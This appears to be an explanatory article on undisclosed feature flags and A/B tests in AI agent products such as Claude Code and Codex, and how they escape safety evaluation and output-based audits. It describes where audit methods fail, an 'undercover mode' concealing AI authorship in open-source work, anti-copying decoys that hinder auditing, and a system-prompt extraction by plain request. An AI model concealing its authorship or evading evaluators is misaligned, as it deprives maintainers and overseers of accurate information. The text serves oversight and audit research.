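# Hidden experimental modes in AI products and what they do to safety evaluation

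## What a hidden experimental mode is

A hidden experimental mode is a behaviour in a released AI product that the developer can switch on for some users and has not disclosed to users or evaluators. The techniques behind it are older than AI products and mostly uncontroversial. Companies that run websites and apps routinely ship features switched off, try a change on one user in a hundred, or show two versions of a page to two groups and keep whichever does better. Developers of AI agents, which write code, browse the web or handle files on a user's behalf, can do the same.

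Hidden modes matter for safety because developers do much of their safety testing before release. In these pre-deployment evaluations, the developer or an outside body tests a model or product to find out, for example, whether it will help someone build a weapon. Developers report the results in a system card, a published account of a model's testing and known risks. Those results apply to the version the testers had. If the developer can later change the product with a switch, some users may get behaviour that nobody tested, and they cannot learn this from the system card.

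### The model and the agent product

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed once training ends. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. An agent combines the model with software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model the current state of the task, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result, repeating until the task ends. This software is called the scaffold, or the "harness" in the paper. An agent product is the whole released application, which includes the model, its tools and everything else around the model that affects what it does.

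*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, writes an agent's configuration at time *t* as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold includes whatever instructs the model or connects it to the outside world. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, likewise counts the system prompt as part of the scaffold. The agent's policy, the rule that links its situation to its next action, depends on both θ and Σ, so a developer can change how the agent acts by changing only Σ. For the same reason, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the harness as part of what an agent evaluation tests.

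In practice a configuration has these parts:

| Part | What it is | A change that needs no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights that process the user's request | Sending some requests to a different model |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message | Adding or deleting one line |
| Tools | What the agent can operate, such as a terminal or a browser | Adding access to e-mail |
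| Permissions | The rules on which actions need the user's approval | Letting the agent run commands without asking |
| Memory | What the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions | Discarding older reasoning |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works on a problem before it answers | Lowering the default from high to medium |
| Safety filters | Separate checks on what goes into and comes out of the model | Raising the threshold at which a filter blocks a request |

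A product's model weights change only when it switches to another model version, which has already been trained. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between March 4 and April 16, 2026, that did not alter the weights. One changed the default reasoning effort, another changed the memory of earlier reasoning, and the third changed the system prompt.

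Such changes can have large effects. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, on four scientific tasks, the information an agent received affected its results more than the size of its model did. They measured task success, though, and safety behaviour may be either more or less stable.

### Feature flags

A developer typically uses a feature flag to change one of these parts for some users and not for others. The simplest flag is a variable in an if-statement. The program runs the new code when the flag is on and the old code when it is off. Tërnava (2026) explains in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* that flags separate deployment from release. Code can be in the live product for weeks before anyone turns it on.

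Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts feature flags into four types by purpose. Release flags let a team ship unfinished work switched off, and Hodgson thinks they should generally last no more than a week or two. Experiment flags divide users into groups for comparison and stay for hours or weeks, until there is enough data. Operations flags let staff turn a feature off quickly when something breaks or the servers are overloaded; a few are kept indefinitely as kill switches. Permission flags give features to particular people, such as paying customers, beta testers or the company's own employees, and can last for years. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, list a fifth type, the development flag, for testing and debugging.

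A flag's purpose can change over time, and a flag that outlives every purpose becomes flag debt. Hodgson describes a product-recommendation panel in an online shop that starts behind a release flag, moves to an experiment flag and ends up behind an operations flag, while the code that checks the flag stays the same. So an evaluator who knows why a flag exists today knows little about how it will be used in six months.

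An evaluator learns more from the source of the flag's value. Some flags get their value when the developer builds the software. Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programs, replaces each check of such a flag with true or false and removes the branch that can no longer run. If the flag was off, the feature is absent from the user's copy, and the developer has to ship a new build to add it. Other flags get their value from a server while the product runs. The shipped code then contains both branches, and the server's reply determines which one runs. GrowthBook's *Build Your Own SDK*, the specification for a flag-management service, sets 60 seconds as the standard time before an application should refresh its stored copy of the flags. A developer can thus change a running product in about a minute without changing its version number.

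Configuration files and start-up options lie between these extremes, and changing them usually requires a restart or redeployment. Hodgson recommends keeping flag values in source control wherever their purpose allows it, because the settings then go through the same tests as the code.

*Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, an analysis of Claude Code's code by one individual, aaronmedina-dev, reports that the product has flags of both sorts. Anthropic's documentation page *Environment variables* confirms that Claude Code fetches flags, and the page lists features that depend on them. The first session after an installation can start in manual permission mode on a plan that otherwise starts in auto mode, because the flags have not arrived yet. An evaluator who recorded only the version number would have no record of which permissions the agent had.

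### How a user ends up in one arm

An A/B test, in the usual case that Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, describe, randomly assigns users to one of two variations of a service. Each variation is an arm. The assignment has to look random across users and yet stay the same for any one user, who should not get a different product on every visit. Developers get both properties from a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. GrowthBook's procedure runs as follows:

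1. Take the user's identifier and a seed, a piece of text specific to the experiment, and join them.
2. Hash the result, hash it again, keep the remainder after division by 10,000, and divide that by 10,000. This gives a number *n* from 0 up to 0.9999.
3. Give each arm a range. If *c* is the share of users in the experiment and *wᵢ* is the weight of arm *i*, the range starts at *sᵢ* = *w₁* + … + *wᵢ₋₁* and ends at *sᵢ* + *c·wᵢ*.
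4. Put the user in the arm whose range contains *n*. If no range contains it, the user gets the ordinary product.

Suppose half of all users take part and the two arms have weights 0.4 and 0.6. The first arm's range is 0 to 0.2, and the second's is 0.4 to 0.7. A user with *n* = 0.15 is in the first arm, and a user with *n* = 0.3 is in neither. If the developer raises *c* to 1, the ranges grow to 0 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 1. The user at 0.15 stays in the first arm, and the user at 0.3 joins it.

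Any server can recompute a user's assignment when the user arrives, so nobody has to store it, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out. In the example from Optimizely's *how bucketing works*, a user who hashes to bucket 1083 of 10,000 always sees variation A, though Optimizely warns that cutting an experiment's traffic and then raising it again can move people between variations. A single user can be in several experiments at once, and the seed keeps those experiments independent of one another. Bakshy and colleagues, who built such a system at Facebook, hash a string like "user_signup.my_exp.button_color.42", in which only the final 42 identifies the user, so the same person is assigned afresh in every experiment.

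A gradual rollout uses the same number *n* with one threshold. Everyone with *n* below 0.01 gets the change, then everyone below 0.1, and so on up to 1, unless the developer sees a problem and stops. In Hodgson's illustration, the team starts with 1% of users and watches engagement and revenue, neither of which measures safety, before going further. The developer can also attach conditions. For example, Bakshy and colleagues show a script that gives a translation feature to 20% of users in the United States and 5% elsewhere.

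An outside tester needs many accounts to reach a small arm, because repeating a test on the same account always gives the same arm. With *k* separate accounts, the chance that at least one falls in a 1% arm is 1 − 0.99*ᵏ*. That is about 63% for 100 accounts, and it takes 299 to pass 95%. These figures assume the accounts are eligible. If the experiment is limited to, say, paying customers in one country, free accounts elsewhere will never reach it. The developer can reach any arm directly, because GrowthBook's specification includes a way to force a chosen arm for quality checks. Giving an evaluator the same override would be technically easy.

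### Two meanings of "dark launch"

In the original sense, a dark launch runs new code in the live product without showing users anything. Willison (2008) noted an early example from Facebook. Before opening its chat service to 70 million users, the company had live pages simulate chat traffic, with no visible interface, to test whether the servers could cope. *Dark Launching* (2020) likewise defines the term as calling new back-end behaviour from existing users' sessions without their being able to tell, but notes that people also use it for releases to a small share of users. In that looser sense, the users who get the change may see it, even though it hasn't been announced to them.

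The strict definition is harder to meet with an agent. A shop can compute a recommendation and discard it without affecting the customer, but a trial component that calls tools may have sent a message or edited a file before its output is discarded, unless the developer disconnects the tools first. Internal review may also miss a dark launch. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and a company that reviewed only such launches would not review dark ones.

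### Hidden from whom

The definition at the start has three independent conditions. The product must be released, the developer rather than the user must control the experimental behaviour, and the developer must not have disclosed it. The behaviour doesn't have to be on, because the definition requires only that the developer can switch it on.

A developer can control a mode remotely without hiding it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes the files that turn Chrome's features and field trials on and off, although several of the recorded updates are labelled "No public description". A list of switch names alone discloses little. A mode could reasonably count as disclosed if an evaluator could tell from the published information what the behaviour is and ask the developer to turn it on.

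A mode disclosed to one party may still be hidden from another. Users who do not know about an experiment cannot decline it, and when the agent does something odd, they have no reason to report more than a bad answer. An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a contracted testing firm, may get an account with every experiment turned off. A regulator who works from documents will miss any mode they leave out, even if every engineer in the company knows about it. The developer's own safety staff can also miss a mode without anyone intending to deceive them. Hodgson expects product staff to take over a flag's settings from developers once it becomes an experiment flag. After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic resolved to have more of its employees use the exact public build.

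In the strict sense, a mode is hidden when neither users nor outside evaluators know about it. If evaluators have tested a mode that users don't know about, the safety evidence covers its behaviour, but consent is still a problem. Being hidden is also different from being untested, since a company can announce a feature and never test it for safety.

A user setting is not a hidden experimental mode, because the user controls it. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2019 study, where developers use flags and end users use configuration options, but *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) describes the border as blurred. Defaults are one reason for this. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it announced the change inside the product, so the change was not hidden. Users could change it back,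 but most kept the company's choice.

A trained-in backdoor is a behaviour that training has put into a model's weights and that a particular input triggers. No flag controls it, the developer may not know it is there, and nobody can remove it by changing a setting. A hidden experimental mode can still activate a backdoor if the mode's flag adds a line to the system prompt that happens to be the trigger. A model that a company uses only internally may be dangerous and undisclosed, but it is not part of a released product.

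### Four test cases

The following hypothetical cases show where the definition is firm and where it needs a decision.

Case A is an agent that normally writes out a plan before it acts. For 1% of users, the developer adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep the plan shorter, and tells nobody. This unannounced A/B test on one line of text is the simplest form of hidden experimental mode. The change may be trivial, but users who read the plan to catch bad actions have less text to check.

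Case B is a background agent designed to run continuously and act without waiting for a request. The developer has shipped it inside the product, switched off for everyone. It counts as a hidden experimental mode even though no user has ever encountered it, because the developer can turn it on remotely. Hodgson says release flags let "incomplete and un-tested codepaths" reach the live product. If the developer had instead set the flag to off at build time, the code would be missing from users' copies and there would be no mode to switch on.

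Case C is a system prompt that only the developer's staff receive. This is realistic, since Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude Code's features go to Anthropic employees first. The case fits the definition if staff use the released product and a permission flag on their accounts selects the prompt, because the developer could extend that flag to customers at any time. It does not fit if staff use a separate internal build. The main danger is the opposite of Case A's. The experimental prompt does not reach customers, but the employees who might notice a fault in the public prompt are not using it.

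In Case D, the developer serves a newly fine-tuned model, an existing model with some further training, to 5,000 users without an announcement. This is a hidden experimental mode like the others, because the product looks the same and a flag routes the users. But the weights differ, so an evaluation of the old model is evidence about a different θ. Turning on the flag may also count legally as two changes, one to the model and one to the system. According to recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new model, and a model becomes an AI system only once it has further components such as a user interface. The European Commission adds that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be a system, so the rules for both apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that the Act and similar frameworks try to give model providers and system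 providers distinct obligations. In Case D, one company may be both.

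## What has been found in released agent products

Claude Code has contained something very similar to Case A. In March 2026 a developer who was building a tool to display Claude Code's plans found that Anthropic was testing shorter plans on paying customers without telling them. On March 31 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's entire source code, including the file that set up the test. Outsiders therefore know far more about the switches in Claude Code than about those in other closed-source products, so more findings about Claude Code don't mean that Anthropic uses hidden modes more than its competitors do.

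### The plan-mode test

In plan mode, Claude Code outlines its approach for the user to approve or reject before it writes any code. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* summarises the developer's post as it stood before a later revision. Of the test's four arms, "null" kept the ordinary plan, and "trim", "cut" and "cap" asked for progressively shorter ones. The cap arm limited plans to 40 lines, ruled out background sections and prose paragraphs, and instructed the model to "delete prose, not file paths" if a plan ran over. When a user left plan mode, the program logged the plan's length, the user's decision and the arm. Users could not opt out. Anthropic ran the test through GrowthBook, so each user would normally have stayed in one arm.

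The exposed file, copied in *source dump of claude code*, confirms the experiment's arms and the flag's name, tengu_pewter_ledger. A comment in the file gives Anthropic's baseline figures, which cover 26.3 million cases, presumably plans, in the two weeks to March 2, 2026. The median plan had 4,906 characters, and a tenth had more than 11,617. Users rejected 20% of plans under 2,000 characters, and the share rose with length to 50% for plans of 20,000 or more.

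The test's main measure was the average cost of a session. Most of the traffic went to Opus 4.6, and text that an Opus model writes costs five times as much as text it reads. A shorter plan still might not save money because, according to the comment, a model in the cap arm could write a plan, count the lines and edit it repeatedly, producing more text in total. The engineer responsible for the test spoke publicly about rate limits, which restrict how much a customer can use the product. A model that writes less would serve both aims, since it is cheaper to run and uses up the customer's allowance more slowly. The file contains no results.

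AI Productivity's complaint is mainly about oversight. Developers read the plan to check whether the agent has understood the task, and this is their main chance to do so before the agent changes anything. If Anthropic shortens the plan without telling users, that check gets weaker without their knowing. Two colleagues could also get plans of different quality and conclude that the product was getting worse. AI Productivity would rather let users set the plan length.

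The defence is that companies routinely test changes like this, and that Anthropic couldn't learn whether shorter plans work without giving them to some users. AI Productivity concedes that some developers prefer short plans. The engineer had also chosen three measures to detect harm: the rates of bad feedback and tool errors, and the number of requests per session (a plan with too little detail leads to more requests for corrections).

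The rejection figures are weaker support for the test than they seem. Hard tasks probably produce plans that are both longer and worse, so users may be rejecting plans for their errors rather than their length. Rejections could also fall because users approve short plans whose mistakes would have been visible in a fuller version. None of the three safeguards would reliably catch this. If a user misses a harmful step in a 40-line plan and the agent carries it out smoothly, there may be no bad feedback, extra request or tool error. Anthropic set up the test to measure cost and usability, but not whether users still caught the agent's mistakes, which matters most for safety.

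Anthropic's own staff were not in the test. As in Case C, they used a different version from customers, in this case a plan mode with an "interview phase". According to the comment in the code, they serve as an untouched reference group. The ordinary version accounted for 99% of plan traffic. The same file sets the number of planning agents by subscription. Enterprise, team and top-tier Max accounts get three, and everyone else gets one unless they override it. Two evaluators with different subscriptions could therefore be testing different configurations even without an experiment.

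### Four grades of evidence

The plan-mode test reached real users. Many other reports of "hidden features" rest on much less, and it helps to grade them by how close the feature is to a user:

- Named: the code mentions the feature, but contains no working version of it.
- Built: the feature looks complete, but nobody can reach it in the public product.
- Switchable: the feature is in the released product, and the developer can turn it on remotely.
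- Live: at least some users have it.

Only switchable and live features can be hidden experimental modes. A built feature needs a new release before it can run, so an evaluator can at least notice the new version number. A feature's grade can also differ between groups of users. The interview phase, for example, was live for Anthropic's staff but switchable for customers, for whom it stayed off unless a remote flag, off by default, was turned on or the user set an environment variable.

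### The Claude Code source exposure

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm, a public registry of software packages. The release included a source map, a debugging file that lets anyone recover the original code from the scrambled version that companies normally ship. *Inside Claude Code*, a news article on the exposure, reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, decoded about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files and posted them. Anthropic took the package down, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

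*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the exposure of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data had leaked. The statement did not discuss what the code contained. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

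Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports dozens of flags for capabilities that appear fully built but unshipped, citing an Anthropic spokesperson. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* counts 44 hidden flags and more than 20 unshipped features. The number of flags is a poor guide to risk because one feature can have several flags and some features are harmless, such as Buddy, an animated pet that comments on the user's work.

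The feature that drew the most attention was KAIROS, an agent that runs in the background around the clock. According to Engineer's Codex, the model receives a prompt every few seconds asking whether anything is worth doing, then acts or stays quiet. It can fix errors, answer messages and update files without being asked. It also has three tools that ordinary Claude Code lacks, for sending notifications to the user's phone, delivering files and watching a code repository for changes. It keeps a log that it cannot erase.

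KAIROS resembles Case B, but the public evidence puts it one grade lower, at "built". *Claude Code · Internal Architecture*, an analysis of the code, describes a build-time flag that gates the feature and a startup check with GrowthBook on whether the account may use it. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the build-time flags were false in the published version, so customers' copies did not contain KAIROS.

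Once Anthropic ships a build that includes KAIROS, the second gate would let the company enable the agent for one account at a time. Another analysis, *KAIROS*, lists separate flags for message channels, repository events and push notifications, so Anthropic could also release the agent in parts.

A related feature, autoDream, could probably be switched on or off remotely. It uses a background agent to review and reorganise Claude Code's memory files once 24 hours and five sessions have passed. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) traces autoDream to its own configuration file and a flag called tengu_onyx_plover, and *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* identifies "tengu_" as the prefix of flags that the program fetches while running. *Inside Claude Code* instead treats autoDream as part of KAIROS, which would mean it was included or left out when the program was built, but this account is less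 specific and so less credible. If the first account is right, Anthropic could have changed how the agent's memory worked for chosen users without a release.

When Claude Code works in a public software repository, its "undercover mode" instructs the model to leave out Anthropic's internal codenames and any mention of Claude Code. Users can force the mode on but not off. Accounts agree on what it does but disagree about its purpose. The independent developer Alex Kim, quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, finds it reasonable to hide codenames but objects to an AI that pretends to be human. The security firm Trend Micro describes the mode as a guard against accidental leaks of internal information. Both descriptions can be true, since an instruction written to protect codenames can also conceal who wrote the code. Engineer's Codex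 reports that Anthropic employees were using the mode to contribute to open-source projects without disclosing the AI's part, which would have left the maintainers who received the code uninformed.

The code logs when a user swears at the agent or complains, a finding Scientific American put in its headline. Kim explains that the log feeds a count of frustrated users and does not change the model's responses, so it is not a mode. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used in other parts of a product. If Anthropic later made the agent respond differently to frustrated users, the log would become part of a configuration.

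Staff and public versions differed in other ways. Employees with an internal build could mark a document for an idle Claude Code to keep up to date, using a helper agent that could edit only that file. *source dump of claude code* also contains an override that matters more for evaluators. It lets a tester set any GrowthBook flag to any value, and a comment in the code recommends it for evaluation software that has to test particular flag settings. The override works only for Anthropic employees, although outside evaluators would need the same tool to reach every switchable feature.

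At least two features in the exposed code reached users openly, which suggests that unreleased features are often just unfinished. Axios notes that remote control, which lets a user steer Claude Code from a phone or another browser, had already rolled out. *Inside Claude Code* listed a voice interface among the hidden features, and by August 2026 the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) covered voice dictation.

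| Finding | Grade in spring 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Numbat, an unreleased model | Named | A comment about what to delete when it launches |
| KAIROS | Built | Source code that the public build leaves out |
| Voice interface | Built, later released | A build-time flag set to false |
| autoDream | Probably switchable | A flag with the prefix for remote control |
| Interview phase in plan mode | Switchable for customers, live for staff | Code that reads a remote flag |
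| Undercover mode | Live for staff | One outside reading of the code |
| Shorter plans | Live for some customers | The source file and the engineer's public account |

### Switches in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also contains unfinished features behind flags, but OpenAI tells users about them. The command "codex features list" prints the flags, and OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* explains how to turn one on or off and save the setting. *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (2026) counts seventeen documented flags at five stages of maturity, including flags that control how the agent runs commands, how it accesses the network and whether several agents work together. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* explains the stages. It advises against using features "under development" and says "stable" features should behave consistently over time.

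These flags are settings rather than hidden modes, because the user controls them and can read about them. An evaluator can save the list with the test results so that someone else can recreate that part of the configuration. But the list covers only the program on the user's computer. OpenAI could send some users' requests to a different model on its servers without changing the list the command prints.

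Developers are also relying more on settings in general. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, including Codex and the exposed copy of Claude Code. For eight of them, it compared versions from about three months apart and found that developers had moved rules for the agent's behaviour from the prompt text into configuration. An evaluator who reads only the system prompt will miss more of those rules than before.

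### Inspecting the program and its traffic

The simplest way to find a variant is to read the program. Claude Code's client runs on the user's own computer, and much of its prompt text was in the public package before the source map made it easy to read, as Engineer's Codex notes. Searching the code can reveal both branches of an experiment, but not which users get which branch or any code that the build tool removed. The flag names are little help. For example, "tengu_pewter_ledger" controls the length of plans.

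A user can see what a particular account receives by routing the program's traffic through a proxy, a relay that records what passes through it. The recording shows the prompts and tool definitions the program sends and the flag values it gets back. Comparing recordings from two accounts can reveal an experiment even if nobody knows which flag controls it.

Developers' defences against copycats can also make a product harder to audit. Engineer's Codex found code in Claude Code that adds decoy tool definitions to requests, to spoil the data of competitors who train models on the product's behaviour. Another mechanism replaces the assistant's text between tool calls with summaries. The analysis cites an estimate that a determined team could get past both mechanisms within an hour. Claude Code also adds a hash to each request to prove that it came from the genuine program, which hinders anyone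 testing the service with a modified client.

A user can also ask the agent for its instructions. In an experiment in *Just Ask* (2026), Claude Code disclosed its system prompt after one plain request, then extracted the prompts of its subagents, the helpers that handle parts of a task. The 40-line limit was an instruction to the model, so users who were given it could plausibly have discovered it by asking. A model can misquote or invent instructions, so its answer needs to be checked against the program or its traffic.

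Privacy settings can spoil all of these methods. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, turning off telemetry (the usage data the program sends to Anthropic) also turns off flag evaluation. In the exposed code, the plan-mode flag defaults to the ordinary plan when no value arrives. An auditor who installed Claude Code with telemetry off, as a careful security team might, would never have seen a shortened plan.

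### Comparing outputs statistically

An auditor may be able to detect a change from a model's outputs even without seeing its cause. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for customers who use a model through an API, which takes in a prompt and returns text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

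The test measures the distance between the reference distribution *P* and the API's distribution *Q* as the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are independent answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are independent answers from the API, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. For *k*, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance is above zero if answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source. The auditor then works out how often a distance that large would arise by chance if *P* and *Q* were identical.

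In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the share of real differences it detects. The differences came from storing the weights at lower precision and from adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. In a separate experiment, the test could usually detect light fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

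Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some were as far from Meta's published weights as a completely different model would be. Only two of the companies had disclosed any change that would alter the outputs. A flagged endpoint is not necessarily less safe or less accurate. On a coding benchmark, the distance between endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

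The method needs a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Llama's weights are public, but nobody outside Anthropic has such a copy of Claude Code's model. An outsider can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, or compare the answers given to two accounts. Either comparison can reveal a difference, but not which version the developer tested for safety.

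Partial changes are also hard to detect. If a provider sends a share *ε* of requests to another model with distribution *R*, then *Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR* and, by definition, MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *ε*²·MMD(*P*, *R*). With a tenth of requests diverted, the distance is a hundredth of what a full substitution would produce. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, instead of a shift in the whole batch. An A/B test that assigns each user to one arm avoids this dilution, but the auditor then needs an account in the changed arm.

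Most of the 2026 work tries to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) tests the limits of what a model knows. Across 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. *AgentProv* (2026) is more relevant to agent products because it compares which tools models choose in set situations. It told apart all 630 pairs of models it tested.

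These methods would be poor at finding a hidden experimental mode because they are designed to ignore most of what such a mode changes. An honest reseller may add its own system prompt, so the result of *KBF* must not depend on the prompt. *API-TAIL* treats default system prompts and undocumented sampling settings as legitimate variation. *AgentProv* relies on tool choices because small changes to the prompt rarely affect them. An auditor could run all three on an account in the cap arm of the plan-mode test and correctly conclude that the model was the advertised one, while the user's plans were being cut to 40 lines.

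*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit another part of the configuration, the reasoning effort, without a trusted reference. This is closer to what evaluators of agent products need, because developers can lower the effort without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default in spring 2026.

### Switches on the server

How much an outsider can find depends on where the developer makes the change. In the plan-mode test, the server chose the arm, but the program on the user's computer contained the instructions for every arm, so one outside developer could find them all. If Anthropic had kept the instructions on its servers and added them to each request after it arrived, they would not have appeared in the program or the traffic. A different model behind the same name or a new threshold in a safety filter would not appear there either. An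 outsider could look for such changes only in the model's outputs, including any information about the model that they contain.

Testing an agent's outputs cannot reveal a feature that is switched off for everyone, because the feature produces no outputs. Outputs are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a mode changes the agent's response to one request in a thousand, a sample of 250 ordinary requests has a 78% chance of containing no affected request. The requests that matter most for safety, such as attempts to misuse the agent, may be even rarer in an auditor's sample unless the auditor deliberately includes them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, using four benchmarks, two of which were sets of harmful requests. It warns that even passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples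 the auditor collected.

A passing result also goes out of date quickly. When flags refresh every minute, the developer can change the configuration during the audit. An auditor who gets different answers later the same day can't tell from the outputs alone whether a flag, a model or a filter changed.

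## Flag debt and untested combinations

An auditor who found every flag in a product would still struggle to test it. Developers tend to add flags faster than they remove them, and each extra on/off flag doubles the number of possible configurations.

### How a temporary flag becomes permanent

Developers intend most flags to be temporary. Once a feature is complete and on for everyone, its release flag has no purpose, but removing the flag takes careful work and users would notice no difference, so developers put it off. Months later, as Tërnava describes, nobody remembers why the flag exists or who is responsible for it. The code on the unused side of the flag stays in the product and can still run.

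Release flags can last far longer than the week or two that Hodgson recommends. In Google's Chrome browser, 53% of them survived more than ten releases, according to an analysis of the years 2010 to 2015 that Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues cite.

Tërnava's April 2026 study measured how flags built up in two large open-source systems. Kubernetes manages programs that run across many servers, and GitLab is a platform for writing and releasing software. Tërnava went through each system's change history up to August 2025 and recorded when developers added and removed flags.

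| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any removed flag had been | 8 | 25 |

The medians account for flags that are still active. Tërnava regards the flags in the last row as permanent in practice. One of them, which controls whether Kubernetes can scale a service down to zero, has been in the earliest test stage since 2019.

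Some of these figures need correcting before they are compared. Kubernetes developers reformatted or re-sorted their list of flags three times, and each flag they moved counted as one removal and one addition. Without those events, the share of added flags later removed falls from 74% to about 60%. GitLab's total grew by an average of 79 flags a year, but most of that growth came in 2020, when the project moved 222 existing development flags into its main code. From the end of 2020 to August 2025, the total rose from 335 to 403, or about 15 a year. Flags still accumulate in both projects, though GitLab's removals have nearly kept up with additions.

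The two lifespans are also similar when measured in releases. Kubernetes releases a new version roughly every quarter and GitLab every month, and the median flag lasts about six releases in both. Two projects are too few to show that this holds elsewhere. Both are open source and officially tell developers to remove a flag once its feature is stable. A company with private code may not do that.

### Knight Capital

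In August 2012 an old flag cost Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The details below come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

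The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg. It left the code on its servers, where a flag could still activate it.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the router once it had bought or sold enough shares to complete the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
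3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It planned to delete Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag to turn on the new code.
4. From July 27 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked. The same flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.
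5. On August 1, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
6. When trading began, the eighth server sent out orders continuously for purchases and sales that were already complete. Staff tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven good servers. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

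The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, which left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a commentary from October 2013, blames the missing test in 2005 more than the missed server. It argues that any code left in a system should go through the full set of tests, even if nobody uses it. The SEC put more weight on the installation, noting that a simple double-check could have averted the event. The commentary's argument is stronger, because a second technician would have prevented this particular accident, but a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken function seven years before anything activated it. The same applies to a switched-off mode in an agent product, which can become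 unsafe when developers change nearby code, even if nobody touches the mode or its flag.

The commentary is less convincing when it dismisses the SEC's complaint that the router had no adequate controls of its own. It likens such controls to asking for the customer's password again in every routine of a program. But the SEC's example was a control that would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no check before the router could have done that.

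Knight's flag also had the same value on all eight servers even though the servers behaved differently, so a list of flag values would have looked correct. To identify a configuration, an evaluator needs both the flag values and the exact code running on each server.

### Cleaning up

Chandratre and Datar (2026), two engineers at the food-delivery company DoorDash, describe flag debt on a much larger scale in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They reported in October 2026 that the company had over 56,000 flags and created about 2,300 more each month. As of May 2026, 1,659 were stale.

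That is only 3%, partly because DoorDash defines staleness narrowly. A flag is stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has marked it as archived or retired, and it is not on a list of exceptions. A flag for an experiment the team abandoned last month is not stale yet.

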